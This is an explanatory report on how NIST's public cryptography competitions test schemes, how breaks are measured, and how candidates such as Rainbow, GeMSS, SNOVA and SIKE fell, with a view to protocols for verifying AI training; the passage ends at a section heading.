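# Open cryptanalysis competitions as public tests of cryptographic standards, and what they imply for protocols that verify AI training

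## Cryptographic competitions and how a break is measured

A cryptographic competition is a public contest in which designers submit encryption methods or related schemes, other specialists spend years trying to break them, and an organiser adopts one or more of the surviving schemes as a standard. The specialists' work is called cryptanalysis, the search for ways to defeat a cryptographic scheme faster than its designers claim is possible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began the first of its four large competitions in 1997, and the cipher it chose now protects most web traffic.

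For nearly every cryptographic scheme in everyday use, nobody has proved that no fast attack exists, so confidence comes mostly from failed attacks. Banks and governments have had to decide for decades how long outsiders must attack a scheme before it deserves trust. The same question may soon matter for arms control, because researchers have proposed cryptographic protocols that would let one state check a rival's claims about how it trained an AI system without seeing the system itself. Few experts have tried to break these protocols, and two states that relied on them would each face a rich opponent with a motive to cheat. It therefore matters how much public attack ordinary ciphers needed before their flaws came out, and how often the flaws came out late.

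### What the schemes do

A block cipher scrambles data in blocks of fixed size using a secret key, and anyone with the same key can reverse this. A hash function condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint without a key, and nobody should be able to find a collision, meaning two messages with the same fingerprint. Both usually repeat one basic scrambling step many times, and each repetition is called a cipher round. A competition round, by contrast, is a stage of a contest after which the organiser drops some candidates.

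A digital signature lets the holder of a private key mark a document so that anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. In practice the signer signs a hash of the document, a fingerprint much shorter than the document itself. NIST remarked during its hash competition that the standard signature algorithms would be much less efficient and practical without a good hash algorithm.

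A key encapsulation mechanism (KEM) is a public-key method for two parties to agree on a secret key. The sender uses the recipient's public key to generate a new secret key and a ciphertext that contains it in encrypted form. The recipient recovers the secret key from the ciphertext with the matching private key. Both can then use the secret key to encrypt bulk data with a block cipher or a similar method, which is much faster than public-key encryption. KEMs and most signature schemes depend on a hardness assumption, the unproved claim that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem efficiently. For the older RSA system, the problem is finding the prime factors of a very large number.

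Designers who enter these competitions publish everything except the keys. NIST's *AES Development* records that the 1997 call for a new block cipher asked for an unclassified, publicly disclosed algorithm that anyone in the world could use without royalties. The rules were much the same twenty years later. NIST's *Minimum Acceptability Requirements* made public disclosure a condition of entry, and its *Requirements for the Submission Packages* (2017) ruled out classified or proprietary designs. The reasoning goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who argued in 1883 that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy has everything but the key. An algorithm that ships in billions of devices will not stay secret anyway, since anyone can take a device apart. Publication may also attract outsiders eager to break the design, whereas only people its owner lets in can examine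 a secret one.

### Security levels

An attacker can always try every key. With a 128-bit key, this takes at most 2^128 trials, and half as many on average. A scheme's security level is the claimed amount of work the best attack requires, measured in bits, where n bits means about 2^n basic operations. A sound block cipher with a 128-bit key therefore has a claimed security level of 128 bits, and cryptanalysts look for an attack that takes less work than trying every key.

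A machine that performs a trillion operations a second would finish 2^64 operations in about seven months, 2^80 in some 38,000 years, and 2^128 in about 10^19 years, which is several hundred million times the age of the universe. A state with a million such machines would finish 2^64 operations in 18 seconds and 2^80 in two weeks, but 2^128 would still take around 10 trillion years. So 64 bits offers no protection against a serious opponent and 80 bits offers little, while at 128 bits extra hardware is no longer a threat and an attacker would need a better method.

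For a given size, a hash function's maximum security is lower because an attacker looking for a collision can choose both messages. Hashing N messages gives roughly N²/2 pairs to compare, and each pair has a 1 in 2^n chance of colliding if the fingerprint has n bits. A collision becomes likely once N reaches about 2^(n/2), so a 256-bit fingerprint gives about 128 bits of security against collisions.

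KEMs and signatures have no such clear ceiling. Their designers estimate how much computation the fastest published algorithm for the underlying mathematical problem would need at a given key size, and pick a size that puts this above the target. The claimed level therefore depends on current knowledge, and a faster algorithm lowers the level of every scheme that relies on the problem as soon as it is published.

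### What counts as a break

Cryptographers define a break using a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the secrets. For a block cipher, the attacker may ask for encryptions of chosen messages and wins by recovering the key. For a signature scheme, the attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message the challenger never signed. The game for encryption schemes is stricter. The attacker submits two messages, the challenger encrypts one at random, and the attacker wins by identifying which one was encrypted noticeably more than half the time. In the strongest common version, the attacker may also ask for the decryption of any ciphertext other than the one being tested. These games deliberately set a strict standard for the defender, and an attack can win one without decrypting any user's messages.

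A theoretical break is an attack that needs less computation than the claimed security level, but still too much to run in practice. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models attack real cryptographic schemes, gives the example of an attack that takes 2^90 operations against a scheme claiming 128 bits of security. This attack is about 275 billion times faster than trying every key, but it would still take 39 million years on a machine that performs a trillion operations per second. Users of the scheme are in no immediate danger, but cryptanalysts take the result seriously because it shows that the designers' analysis was wrong, and because later researchers often reduce the computation a published attack needs.

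A practical break is an attack that someone has run, or could run, on available computers. What counts as practical therefore depends on the attacker's resources. Fluri and colleagues treat attacks that need more than 2^60 operations as infeasible. At a trillion operations a second, 2^60 operations would take about 13 days. That limit is reasonable for a university group, but a government could run much larger attacks.

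The third kind of result cryptanalysts publish, and the most common for schemes that hold up well, is an attack on a weakened version, such as one with fewer cipher rounds. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which won NIST's first competition, has 10 cipher rounds when it uses a 128-bit key. According to figures that Fluri and colleagues collected, the best attack on a 5-round version takes about 2^16 operations, a tiny fraction of a second on the machine above. The best attack on 6 rounds takes 2^40 operations, or about one second. The best attack on 7 rounds takes roughly 2^99 operations, or 20 billion years, and also needs about 2^97 units of data and 2^98 of memory, which nobody will ever have. The security margin is the gap between the full scheme and the strongest version with a known attack, even an impractical one, so here it is 3 cipher rounds out of 10.

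The jump in difficulty between 6 and 7 rounds shows why a security margin is hard to interpret. Difficulty does not rise smoothly with the number of rounds, so a scheme may have barely enough rounds to be secure or many more than it needs, and a technique that works on a weakened version may not extend to the full one. A large margin is good evidence that today's methods will not break the full scheme, but weaker evidence that undiscovered methods will not.

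Practical breaks are also much easier to check than theoretical ones. In the test that Fluri and colleagues built, an attack script plays the game against fresh secrets and either wins or loses, so no expert has to judge it. Nobody can run an attack of 2^90 operations, so other cryptanalysts have to check the argument on paper, and an error in the estimated number of operations can go unnoticed for some time. NIST reflected this in its guidance for the post-quantum contest, encouraging reviewers to demonstrate attacks on the full-strength parameters and also to run practical attacks on smaller ones.

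A scheme with no published break may be strong or may have received little attention, and the published record alone does not always show which. Fluri and colleagues gathered 183 candidates from NIST's four competitions, excluding every winner except AES. They found known practical breaks for 47. For the other 136, they found either no attack or only attacks too slow to run. Some of those 136 survived years of determined effort by skilled cryptanalysts. Others left their competition early and then received little attention, and Fluri and colleagues think it plausible that practical attacks on them exist and that nobody has looked for them.

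### From call to standard

NIST's post-quantum process is the fullest example of the stages of a competition. Its purpose was to replace RSA and the other public-key systems that a large quantum computer would break. NIST asked people not to treat the process as a competition because, according to its *Call for Proposals*, it might not be possible to make a well-supported judgement about which candidate was better when their mathematical foundations differed. People still called it one, including NIST's Dustin Moody, who gave talks about the "competition" with the word in quotation marks.

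NIST published draft requirements for the contest in August 2016 and took public comments until September, according to slides by NIST's Chen. The formal call followed on 20 December 2016, with a deadline of 30 November 2017. Teams that submitted their packages two months early got a completeness check and a chance to fix any gaps. Each package had to contain a specification, supporting documents, source code and patent statements, all in English. The source code had to include a reference version and a version optimized for speed, along with test values that others could use to check it. Industrial Cyber's *NIST seeks comments on three draft FIPS documents covering post-quantum cryptography*, citing NIST's notice, reports that 69 of the 82 submissions met the conditions.

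NIST posted all 69 submissions for anyone to attack, and in April 2018 held a conference where the submitters explained their designs and answered questions. NIST's *Evaluation Process* allowed 12 to 18 months for the first round. Teams could not change their submissions during that time, partly because NIST had limited staff and partly because reviewers cannot do much with a design that keeps changing. NIST's minimum checklist for its own work in this round covered only whether the code reproduced the test values and how fast it ran. An internal panel also assessed security, but it drew heavily on what outsiders sent in.

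Those outsiders write papers, give conference talks, argue on a public mailing list and file official comments, which NIST posts in full. Many have their own entries in the contest, which gives them good reason to find fault with the others. The attacks can surprise even the organisers. After the first round of the hash competition, Bill Burr of NIST said his team was "more than a little amazed by the ingenuity of some of the attacks", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Cryptographic showdown, Round 2* (2010).

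At the end of a competition round, NIST narrows the field, mainly on security, efficiency and patent questions, and publishes its reasons in a status report. It may ask teams with similar designs to merge. The remaining teams can then make small changes, called tweaks. Only the submitters may propose a tweak, they must justify it in writing, and NIST rejects any change big enough to require a major new evaluation. This limit keeps earlier analysis relevant, since an attack's failure against the previous version is little evidence that a redesign is secure. In *Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition*, Chang, Perlner and colleagues (2012) noted that the submitters of two of the five finalists, Grøstl and Skein, had made larger changes in response to attacks on earlier versions, but judged that most of the earlier analysis still applied.

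The cycle then repeats with fewer candidates. NIST had planned two such cycles for the post-quantum process, with the option of a third, but ran four. NIST alone makes the final decision, without a vote. On 5 July 2022 it announced its first four choices and listed the remaining steps: writing draft standards in coordination with the submission teams, taking public comments, revising the drafts and formally approving them. It published drafts of three standards in August 2023 and the finished versions in August 2024. Some details, including the exact parameter sets, were still open at this late stage. That bothered people on the mailing list, where Dan Brown of BlackBerry warned, "Small changes in cryptography can mean big changes in security."

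NIST estimated at the outset that some algorithms could be ready for selection after three to five years. It made its first choices four years and seven months after the submission deadline.

### The four competitions

The AES competition was the model for the later ones. The hash competition, which produced SHA-3, was a response to attacks on older hash functions. The most important attack, by Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues, raised serious doubts about SHA-1, which was then a government standard. The lightweight competition sought schemes that small devices such as sensors could run. Submissions had to provide authenticated encryption, which hides a message and reveals any tampering with it, and could also provide hashing. The table draws on the NIST pages and reports already named, on NIST's *Lightweight Cryptography* and the *Timeline* for that project, and, for the post-quantum work, on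 NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* and *PQC Standardization Process* (2017). In the table, public review runs from the day NIST named the first-round candidates to the day it announced its choice. FIPS stands for Federal Information Processing Standard and SP for Special Publication.

| Competition | Formal call | Candidates | Competition rounds | Chosen | Public review before the choice | Standard |
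|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES (block cipher) | 12 September 1997 | 15 | 2 | Rijndael, 2 October 2000 | 2 years 1 month | FIPS 197, November 2001 |
| SHA-3 (hash function) | 2 November 2007 | 64 submitted, 51 accepted | 3 | Keccak, 2 October 2012 | 3 years 10 months | FIPS 202, August 2015 |
| Lightweight cryptography (authenticated encryption, optional hashing) | 27 August 2018 | 57 submitted, 56 accepted | 3 | Ascon, 7 February 2023 | 3 years 10 months | SP 800-232, August 2025 |
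| Post-quantum cryptography (KEMs and signatures) | 20 December 2016 | 82 submitted, 69 accepted | 4 | CRYSTALS-Kyber (KEM), CRYSTALS-Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ (signatures), 5 July 2022; HQC (KEM), 11 March 2025 | 4 years 6 months; HQC 7 years 3 months | FIPS 203 (Kyber), FIPS 204 (Dilithium) and FIPS 205 (SPHINCS+), August 2024; FIPS 206 (Falcon) in development; HQC still to come |

NIST has let outsiders attack the candidates for between two and seven years before choosing winners. Drafting and approving the first standard from each contest took another 14 to 34 months, during which new attacks could still appear. A winning scheme has therefore been open to public attack for at least three years by the time NIST publishes it as a standard.

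The number of years a scheme has been public is only a crude measure of the effort spent attacking it. By Bernstein's count in *Cryptographic competitions* (2014), the AES contest drew 15 designs from 50 cryptographers and the SHA-3 contest drew 64 from 200, so SHA-3 reviewers had about four times as many designs to analyze. Even the five SHA-3 finalists, all under review for the same 46 months, received uneven attention. Chang and colleagues thought the analysis of three had a great deal of depth, that of Keccak somewhat less, and that of JH relatively little. An assessment of a scheme should therefore consider who attacked it and what they tried, as well as how long it has been public. If only a handful of people have read a protocol, ten years of being public may provide less assurance than one competition round.

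Kyber and Dilithium, the two post-quantum schemes that NIST recommends for most uses, both depend on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions with extra algebraic symmetry. That symmetry makes the schemes smaller and faster, but it may also help attackers. NIST chose HQC, which relies on a different branch of mathematics, as a second KEM in case lattice schemes are broken. HQC was still unfinished in early December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026), while federal agencies were pressing users to move to the new standards faster because of recent AI discoveries about some existing cryptography.

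NIST opened another call for signature schemes in September 2022, mainly for designs that do not use structured lattices. It received 50 submissions and accepted 40, according to Identity Week's *Evaluation of digital signature candidates that answered NIST's call for standardisation*. Nine reached the third round in May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation in the second, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). Eight remained by mid-October, after HAWK's team withdrew the only lattice scheme among the nine, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*.

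## How candidates were eliminated in the NIST post-quantum competition

NIST accepted 69 designs into its post-quantum competition in December 2017 and eventually chose five. Some of the others were eliminated because outsiders broke them. Many were unbroken but were eliminated because they were slow, had large keys or did the same job as a better design. Only the breaks are evidence of how often expert designers overrate their own schemes, so the table separates them from the other eliminations.

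| Competition round | Candidates at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First, December 2017 to January 2019 | 69 | 26 advanced, some of them mergers; attackers had broken 21 of the 69 submissions |
| Second, to July 2020 | 26 | 15 advanced; 5 left after serious attacks, 5 on other grounds and 1 by merger |
| Third, to July 2022 | 15 | NIST chose 4 and kept 4 for further study; 2 left after serious attacks and 5 on other grounds |
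| Fourth, to March 2025 | 4 | NIST chose HQC; attackers broke SIKE; 2 left on other grounds |

### The first two rounds

The first schemes were broken within days of publication, and five teams withdrew during the first round after others broke their schemes. On 30 January 2019, NIST (2019) announced the 26 candidates that would continue. *Status Report on the First Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Alperin-Sheriff and colleagues, 2019) lists nine signature schemes and 17 KEMs or other public-key encryption schemes among them.

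NIST eliminated at least 17 candidates in the first round that nobody had broken. The failure rates in Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) imply that attackers had broken 21 of the 69 submissions by the end of that round, leaving 48 unbroken. Only 31 submissions advanced, counting each part of a merged scheme separately, as Fluri and colleagues do.

The second round ended in July 2020 with 15 candidates remaining. Five of the eleven that did not advance had suffered serious attacks: the signature schemes LUOV and MQDSS, and the KEMs LEDAcrypt, ROLLO and RQC. NTS-KEM merged into a similar scheme, Classic McEliece. NIST dropped the other five mainly because they compared poorly with their rivals. NewHope, for instance, was a lattice KEM much like Kyber, which NIST preferred.

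Magali Bardet and colleagues attacked ROLLO and RQC using faster ways they had found to solve two related matrix problems. One of these problems, MinRank, is to find a combination of given matrices that has unusually low rank, meaning that a few of its rows generate all the others. Their method was soon used in attacks on quite different schemes.

NIST split the 15 remaining candidates into seven finalists, which it considered the most promising, and eight alternates. *Status Report on the Second Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2020) lists the alternates as BIKE, FrodoKEM, HQC, NTRU Prime, SIKE, GeMSS, Picnic and SPHINCS+. Attacks broke two of the 15, the finalist Rainbow and the alternate GeMSS, before the third round ended.

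### Rainbow

Rainbow and GeMSS are multivariate signature schemes. The public key is a list of quadratic polynomials in many variables over a small finite field, and a signature is an input for which the polynomials produce the hash of the message. Anyone can check a signature by evaluating the polynomials. Forging one means solving a large system of quadratic equations, which is very hard in general. The signer can solve it because the polynomials have a hidden structure. An attacker can therefore look for that structure instead of trying to solve the general problem.

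Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed Rainbow in 2005 as a two-layer version of an older scheme called Oil and Vinegar. Researchers actively attacked Rainbow and its predecessors for some years. According to Beullens's *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, the attacks seemed to stop improving after 2008, until Rainbow's entry in the NIST contest renewed researchers' interest. During the second round, two groups improved the known attacks, and the Rainbow team slightly enlarged its parameters. In October 2020, Beullens's *ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT* announced an attack that cut Rainbow's security by 20, 40 and 55 bits at its three levels. The team answered that its parameters still met NIST's requirements. Sixteen months later, Beullens published the attack that ended Rainbow's candidacy.

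The private key includes a secret space of inputs on which every public polynomial P equals zero. The attacker picks a random vector x and computes the map

D(y) = P(x + y) − P(x) − P(y)

from the public key. This map is linear in y because the polynomials are quadratic. Rainbow's construction forces D to send the secret space into another hidden space of the same dimension. On the secret space, D therefore behaves like a random square matrix, and over a field of q elements such a matrix sends some nonzero vector to zero with probability of about 1/q. Rainbow's smallest parameters used q = 16, so about one choice of x in 15 works.

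When it does, some secret vector o satisfies both D(o) = 0 and P(o) = 0. The first condition is a set of 64 linear equations, which remove 64 of the 96 unknowns in the smallest second-round version. The remaining quadratic system has about twice as many equations as unknowns and is small enough for a laptop to solve in 3 hours and 32 minutes. The search needs 15 tries on average, which takes 53 hours. One secret vector is enough to remove Rainbow's outer layer, and a much older attack then quickly breaks the small Oil and Vinegar scheme underneath, giving the attacker a full private key that can sign any message.

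The estimated work fell from 2^123 to 2^61 elementary logic gates, the unit cryptographers use for such estimates. Breaking the third-round parameters would take about 256 times as much work, or roughly a year and a half on the same laptop, and an attacker could split the tries among many machines. That attack needed an estimated 2^69 gates, compared with 2^127 for the best earlier attack and a NIST target of 2^143. At the two higher security levels, the new attacks needed 2^157 and 2^206 gates, so the break was only theoretical there.

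The break did little damage to users because Rainbow was not yet a standard. The maintainers of liboqs, an open-source library of post-quantum schemes, removed the lowest security level from version 0.7.2, according to GitLab's *oqs's Post-Quantum Signature scheme Rainbow level I parametersets broken*. But Rainbow was 17 years old, and NIST had ranked it among its three best signature candidates less than two years before. The attack's key observation requires little more than undergraduate linear algebra. Attacks on Rainbow had made little progress for more than a decade, at least as much because few people were trying as because the design was strong.

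### GeMSS

GeMSS is a version of an even older scheme, Hidden Field Equations (HFE), which Jacques Patarin published in 1996. The designers' description, *GeMSS*, called HFE and its variants the most studied schemes in multivariate cryptography. It also noted that nobody had reported a practical attack on Quartz, a closely related scheme on which they had modeled GeMSS.

The signer's secret in HFE is a polynomial in a single variable over a very large field. Written out over a small field, it looks like a system of quadratic polynomials in many variables. Signing requires solving the secret polynomial, which takes longer as its degree D rises. The GeMSS designers therefore kept D fairly low, at 513 in the main version, and for extra security withheld some equations from the public key and mixed in some extra variables. Earlier MinRank attacks had to find a combination of matrices whose rank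 was about log₂ D plus the number of missing equations plus the number of extra variables, which came to 10 + 12 + 12 = 34 for the smallest main version.

In 2021, Tao, Petzoldt and Ding rearranged the MinRank problem so that the rank was only 10 (*Efficient Key Recovery for all HFE Signature Variants*). The work needed to solve MinRank grows exponentially with the rank, so this removed most of the security the modifications were supposed to add. The missing equations no longer helped, and the extra variables helped only a little. Ding had also co-designed Rainbow, a rival candidate in the competition.

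The attack needed about 2^139 gates to break the smallest main version, where NIST asked for 2^143. At the highest security level, it needed 2^166 against a target of 2^272. Bardet's newer method for MinRank lowers these estimates to 2^118 and 2^121, though the new figures depend on a conjecture that Tao and colleagues tested by experiment but did not prove. The highest-level version is then hardly stronger than the smallest, because all the main versions used the same D. The estimate for one fast variant fell to 2^72 gates. If a gate counts as one operation, a state with a million machines, each performing a trillion operations a second, would need about 80 minutes to break that variant.

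The break was theoretical for the main versions of GeMSS, since nobody recovered a full-size key, but it still eliminated the scheme. Tao and colleagues calculated that restoring the highest security level would require raising the parameter D from 513 to at least 524,289, which would make signing about 14 million times slower.

### The 2022 selections and HQC

The other five candidates eliminated after the third round had faced no comparable attack. FrodoKEM avoids structured lattices, which makes it more conservative but slower and larger. NTRU, NTRU Prime and SABER were lattice KEMs that served much the same purpose as Kyber, and Picnic competed with SPHINCS+ as a signature scheme that depends only on hash functions and similar components.

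NIST kept four KEMs for a fourth round because it wanted an alternative to Kyber. Researchers broke one of them, SIKE, within weeks. The security of the other three, BIKE, Classic McEliece and HQC, depends on the difficulty of correcting errors in a message when the error-correcting code is random or its structure is unknown. Classic McEliece has very small ciphertexts, but even its smallest public key is about 261,000 bytes, more than 300 times the size of Kyber's smallest.

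In March 2025, NIST chose HQC over BIKE, largely because it considered the mathematical estimate of HQC's decryption failure rate more reliable. In both schemes, a correctly formed ciphertext occasionally fails to decrypt, and an attacker who collects enough failures can work out the private key. The failure rate must therefore be around 1 in 2^128, which is too low to measure by experiment. BIKE had smaller keys and ciphertexts, and no attack had broken it.

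Attacks also changed some of the schemes that won. Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, credited cryptanalysis with correcting design mistakes in schemes that NIST later standardized. In 2022, for example, three NIST researchers found that one version of SPHINCS+ at the highest security level was about 40 bits weaker than its designers claimed. The SPHINCS+ team repaired it by using a larger hash function. A count of eliminated candidates omits real flaws like this one.

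### Did surviving a round predict survival?

In a 2023 study, Bernstein tried to measure whether the selection process had reduced the risk of failure. He was not a neutral observer, since he had helped design SPHINCS+, Classic McEliece and NTRU Prime, and NIST had chosen Kyber over NTRU Prime. The study counts a submission as a failure if public attacks show that its smallest proposed parameters are easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key, the minimum NIST asked for. A theoretical break is enough, even if the team could repair the scheme with larger parameters.

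He compared failure rates in three overlapping groups. By 2023, 48 percent of all 69 submissions had failed, compared with 25 percent of those still unbroken at the end of the first round and 36 percent of those that NIST selected for the second round.

The failure rate drops from 48 to 25 percent, as expected, because the smaller group excludes designs that attackers had already broken. Even so, one in four designs that survived more than a year of open attack failed within about the next four years. The 36 percent failure rate among the schemes NIST picked is harder to explain. If NIST's experts could tell strong designs from weak ones, their picks should have failed less often than the unbroken designs as a whole, but they failed more often.

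NIST's selection may have favored weaker schemes, because it rewarded speed and small keys, which designers often get by adding mathematical structure or trimming the security margin. The selected schemes may also have failed more often because researchers kept attacking them but quickly lost interest in the schemes that NIST dropped. Both effects probably contributed, and Bernstein's figures cannot separate them. He warned that the true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

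The known rate has already risen slightly. Fluri and colleagues reported that in 2026, AI models found a new attack on KINDI, which exposed an error in its published security proof, and exploited a gap in LIMA's specification. NIST had dropped both candidates after the first round.

### The second signature competition

After Rainbow and GeMSS were eliminated, two of the three signature schemes NIST chose depended on structured lattices, and the third, SPHINCS+, was slow and had large signatures. NIST issued a separate call for signature schemes in 2022 to find alternatives. It announced the first-round candidates in July 2023 and began the second round in October 2024, according to its *Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

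*Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) lists 14 second-round candidates. One merged two earlier submissions, so 25 of the original 40 did not advance. Six of the 14 (FAEST, Mirath, MQOM, PERK, RYDE and SDitH) use MPC-in-the-head, in which the signer simulates a joint computation by several imaginary parties, publishes commitments to what each party saw, and opens some of them to prove knowledge of the secret key. Four others (UOV, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA) are forms of Oil and Vinegar. CROSS and LESS are based on error-correcting codes, HAWK on lattices, and SQIsign on maps between elliptic curves.

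Oil and Vinegar (UOV) was attractive because its signatures can be as short as 96 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of Dilithium. Its public keys are large, about 43 kilobytes at the lowest security level according to Beullens, and MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA add structure to shrink them. In early 2025 Lars Ran presented the wedge attack, a new method that uses the algebra of exterior products to expose the secret space. It works best over fields in which 1 + 1 = 0, which designers like because computers handle them efficiently. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) reports that three of UOV's four parameter sets fell below their security targets and that one version of MAYO lost about 30 bits of security. The attack did not weaken QR-UOV, which uses a different kind of field.

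SNOVA, which had the most added structure and the smallest public keys of the four, was weakened the most. In *Exploiting SNOVA's Structure in the Wedge Product Attack*, Le, Bros and colleagues (2025) used that structure to reduce the computation the attack needs. For one parameter set, their estimate of that computation fell from 160 bits to 94, and they concluded that all the parameters SNOVA's team had updated for the second round were broken. The result depends on a conjecture they were still testing, and 2^94 operations are still too many to carry out in practice.

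On 14 May 2026, NIST advanced nine candidates: all four Oil and Vinegar schemes, including SNOVA despite the attacks on it, and FAEST, MQOM, SDitH, HAWK and SQIsign. *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (NIST IR 8610; Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasons. Four of the researchers who had attacked SNOVA also signed the report.

The five eliminated candidates had mostly withstood attacks better than SNOVA had. Attacks had forced changes to CROSS and reduced LESS's security by between 12 and 24 bits, but NIST also objected to the size of CROSS's signatures and to LESS's large keys and slow operations. *NIST Narrows the Field* reports that Mirath, PERK and RYDE lost to other MPC-in-the-head schemes that were faster or had better-studied foundations.

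NIST said it kept the multivariate schemes because nobody had broken the basic Oil and Vinegar construction, new parameters over other fields seemed to resist the attacks, and no other family offered such short signatures at comparable speed. It also wrote of SNOVA's "concerning history of cryptanalysis". John Mattsson, a reader on the mailing list, quoted a line from the report in which NIST called itself "unlikely to standardize them without a further round of evaluation". In its *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), NIST estimated that the third round would last about two years. HAWK has since been withdrawn, leaving eight candidates.

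### What elimination rates can show

Elimination is not a reliable sign that a candidate was insecure, so measuring how often designs fail requires counting the attacks themselves. In the second and third rounds of the main competition, 18 candidates were eliminated without being chosen or kept for further study, and serious attacks had been found against seven of them. In the signature competition, SNOVA stayed after an attack on all its current parameters, while unbroken schemes were eliminated.

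Even that count depends on how a break is defined. Fluri and colleagues count only practical breaks, which better reflects immediate danger to users. They list SIKE as the only candidate from any NIST competition to be practically broken after getting past the second round. Rainbow is missing from their list, presumably because an attack on its final parameters takes 2^69 gates, above their limit of 2^60 operations. Bernstein counts Rainbow and also attacks that nobody could run, so his 48 percent is the better measure of how often designers misjudged their schemes.

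Both counts are lower bounds, and they are weakest for the candidates eliminated early. Finding a flaw takes a specialist weeks or months. While a scheme is in the competition, a successful attack can change a future standard and will probably make a good paper, but those rewards mostly disappear after elimination. The 17 or more unbroken designs that left in January 2019 had been open to attack for about 13 months, while attackers divided their attention among 69 candidates. The error in KINDI's proof was present throughout that time and was found seven years later, when someone could use a machine to examine schemes that no longer interested the experts.

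## How SIKE was broken after eleven years

SIKE was one of the four KEMs that NIST kept for a fourth round. Specialists had studied its underlying key exchange since 2011, and Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version of SIKE. On 30 July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that recovered a private key for each proposed parameter set in less than a day on a single processor core.

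SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation) adapts Supersingular Isogeny Diffie-Hellman (SIDH), which David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. SIKE was attractive for its small public keys and ciphertexts, and its mathematics was unlike that of any other KEM in the contest.

### Secret walks between curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 6x² + x, with a rule for adding two points on the curve to get a third. An isogeny is a map from one curve to another that respects this addition. For the isogenies in SIKE, the degree is the number of points the map sends to zero. Degrees multiply when one isogeny follows another, so an isogeny of degree 3^b can be split into b steps of degree 3.

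SIDH uses a special class of curves called supersingular curves. They form a network in which each curve is a node and each isogeny of degree 2 or 3 is a link. The network has about p/12 curves, where p is the prime that sets the size of the number system. For the smallest SIKE parameters, that is roughly 2^430 curves. The network is so well connected that a short random walk can end almost anywhere.

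Alice and Bob start from the same public curve. Alice's secret walk has *a* steps of degree 2, Bob's has *b* steps of degree 3, and each publishes the curve where the walk ended. The prime is p = 2^a·3^b − 1, with 2^a and 3^b about equal. Each must then repeat their secret walk from the other's curve, and both should arrive at the same final curve, which gives them a shared key. But the directions for each walk are defined only on the starting curve, so they can't be used directly on the other person's curve.

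Jao and De Feo solved this with auxiliary points. Bob has two public points on the starting curve, P_B and Q_B. He chooses a secret integer s and computes P_B + sQ_B, which determines his walk. Alice publishes her final curve together with the images of P_B and Q_B under her isogeny. Bob combines these images using the same s, and the resulting point determines his walk onward from Alice's curve. Alice does the same with two points of her own, P_A and Q_A, whose images Bob publishes.

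Alice's points P_A and Q_A are torsion points, meaning that adding 2^a copies of either one gives zero. Every other point with this property is a combination of P_A and Q_A. Anyone can therefore use Bob's public key to work out what his secret isogeny does to every such point.

Without the auxiliary points, an attacker would face the plain isogeny problem of finding a path between two given curves. The best general method, walking from both curves until the paths meet, takes about p^(1/4) steps, or some 2^108 for the smallest SIKE parameters (Castryck and Decru, 2023, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*). The auxiliary points make the problem different and possibly easier. Within days of the attack, Onuki (2022), in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, compared the two problems and marked only the version with auxiliary points as attacked.

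### Testing one step at a time

Castryck and Decru found a way to check a guess about part of Bob's walk. If an attacker guesses Bob's first step correctly, an isogeny of degree 3^(b−1) leads from the guessed curve to Bob's public curve and agrees with the point images he published. There is almost certainly no such isogeny if the guess is wrong. An attacker who can tell the two cases apart can recover the walk step by step instead of searching for all of it at once.

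The test uses surfaces. The product of two elliptic curves is a two-dimensional object, or surface, and isogenies exist between surfaces too. Products are extremely rare. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, puts their number at about p²/288, compared with about p³/2880 surfaces that are not products. A random walk that starts from a product therefore in practice never ends at another product, since the probability is around 10/p.

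Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem describes the exception. Two isogenies that start from the same curve, and whose degrees m and n have no common factor, together determine an isogeny between surfaces. This isogeny has degree m + n, in a suitable sense, and both starts and ends at a product. The attacker lets m be the degree of the rest of Bob's walk and chooses n so that m + n = 2^a, because Bob has published the information needed to follow a surface isogeny of that degree. In a toy example from Castryck and Decru's talk, three steps of Bob's walk remain, so m = 3³ = 27. The points have order 2⁶ = 64, so the attacker has to supply an isogeny of degree 64 − 27 = 37.

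The attack then runs as follows:

1. Guess the next step of Bob's walk and compute the curve it leads to.
2. From that curve, build an auxiliary isogeny whose degree is 2^a minus the degree of the rest of Bob's walk.
3. Join the curve at the end of the auxiliary isogeny to Bob's public curve, forming a surface. The published points and their counterparts on the other curve determine a walk of a steps from this surface.
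4. Follow the walk and check whether the last surface splits into two elliptic curves. This comes down to whether one determinant equals zero.
5. If it splits, keep the guess. If not, try another direction.

After his first step, Bob has three possible next steps from each curve, so two tests are always enough to find the right one. The attacker usually has to guess the first few steps together, so that the degree in step 2 is positive and has a convenient form. After that, each step reveals one base-3 digit of Bob's secret integer. With the whole integer, the attacker can compute the shared key as Bob does.

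### What the attack needed from the starting curve

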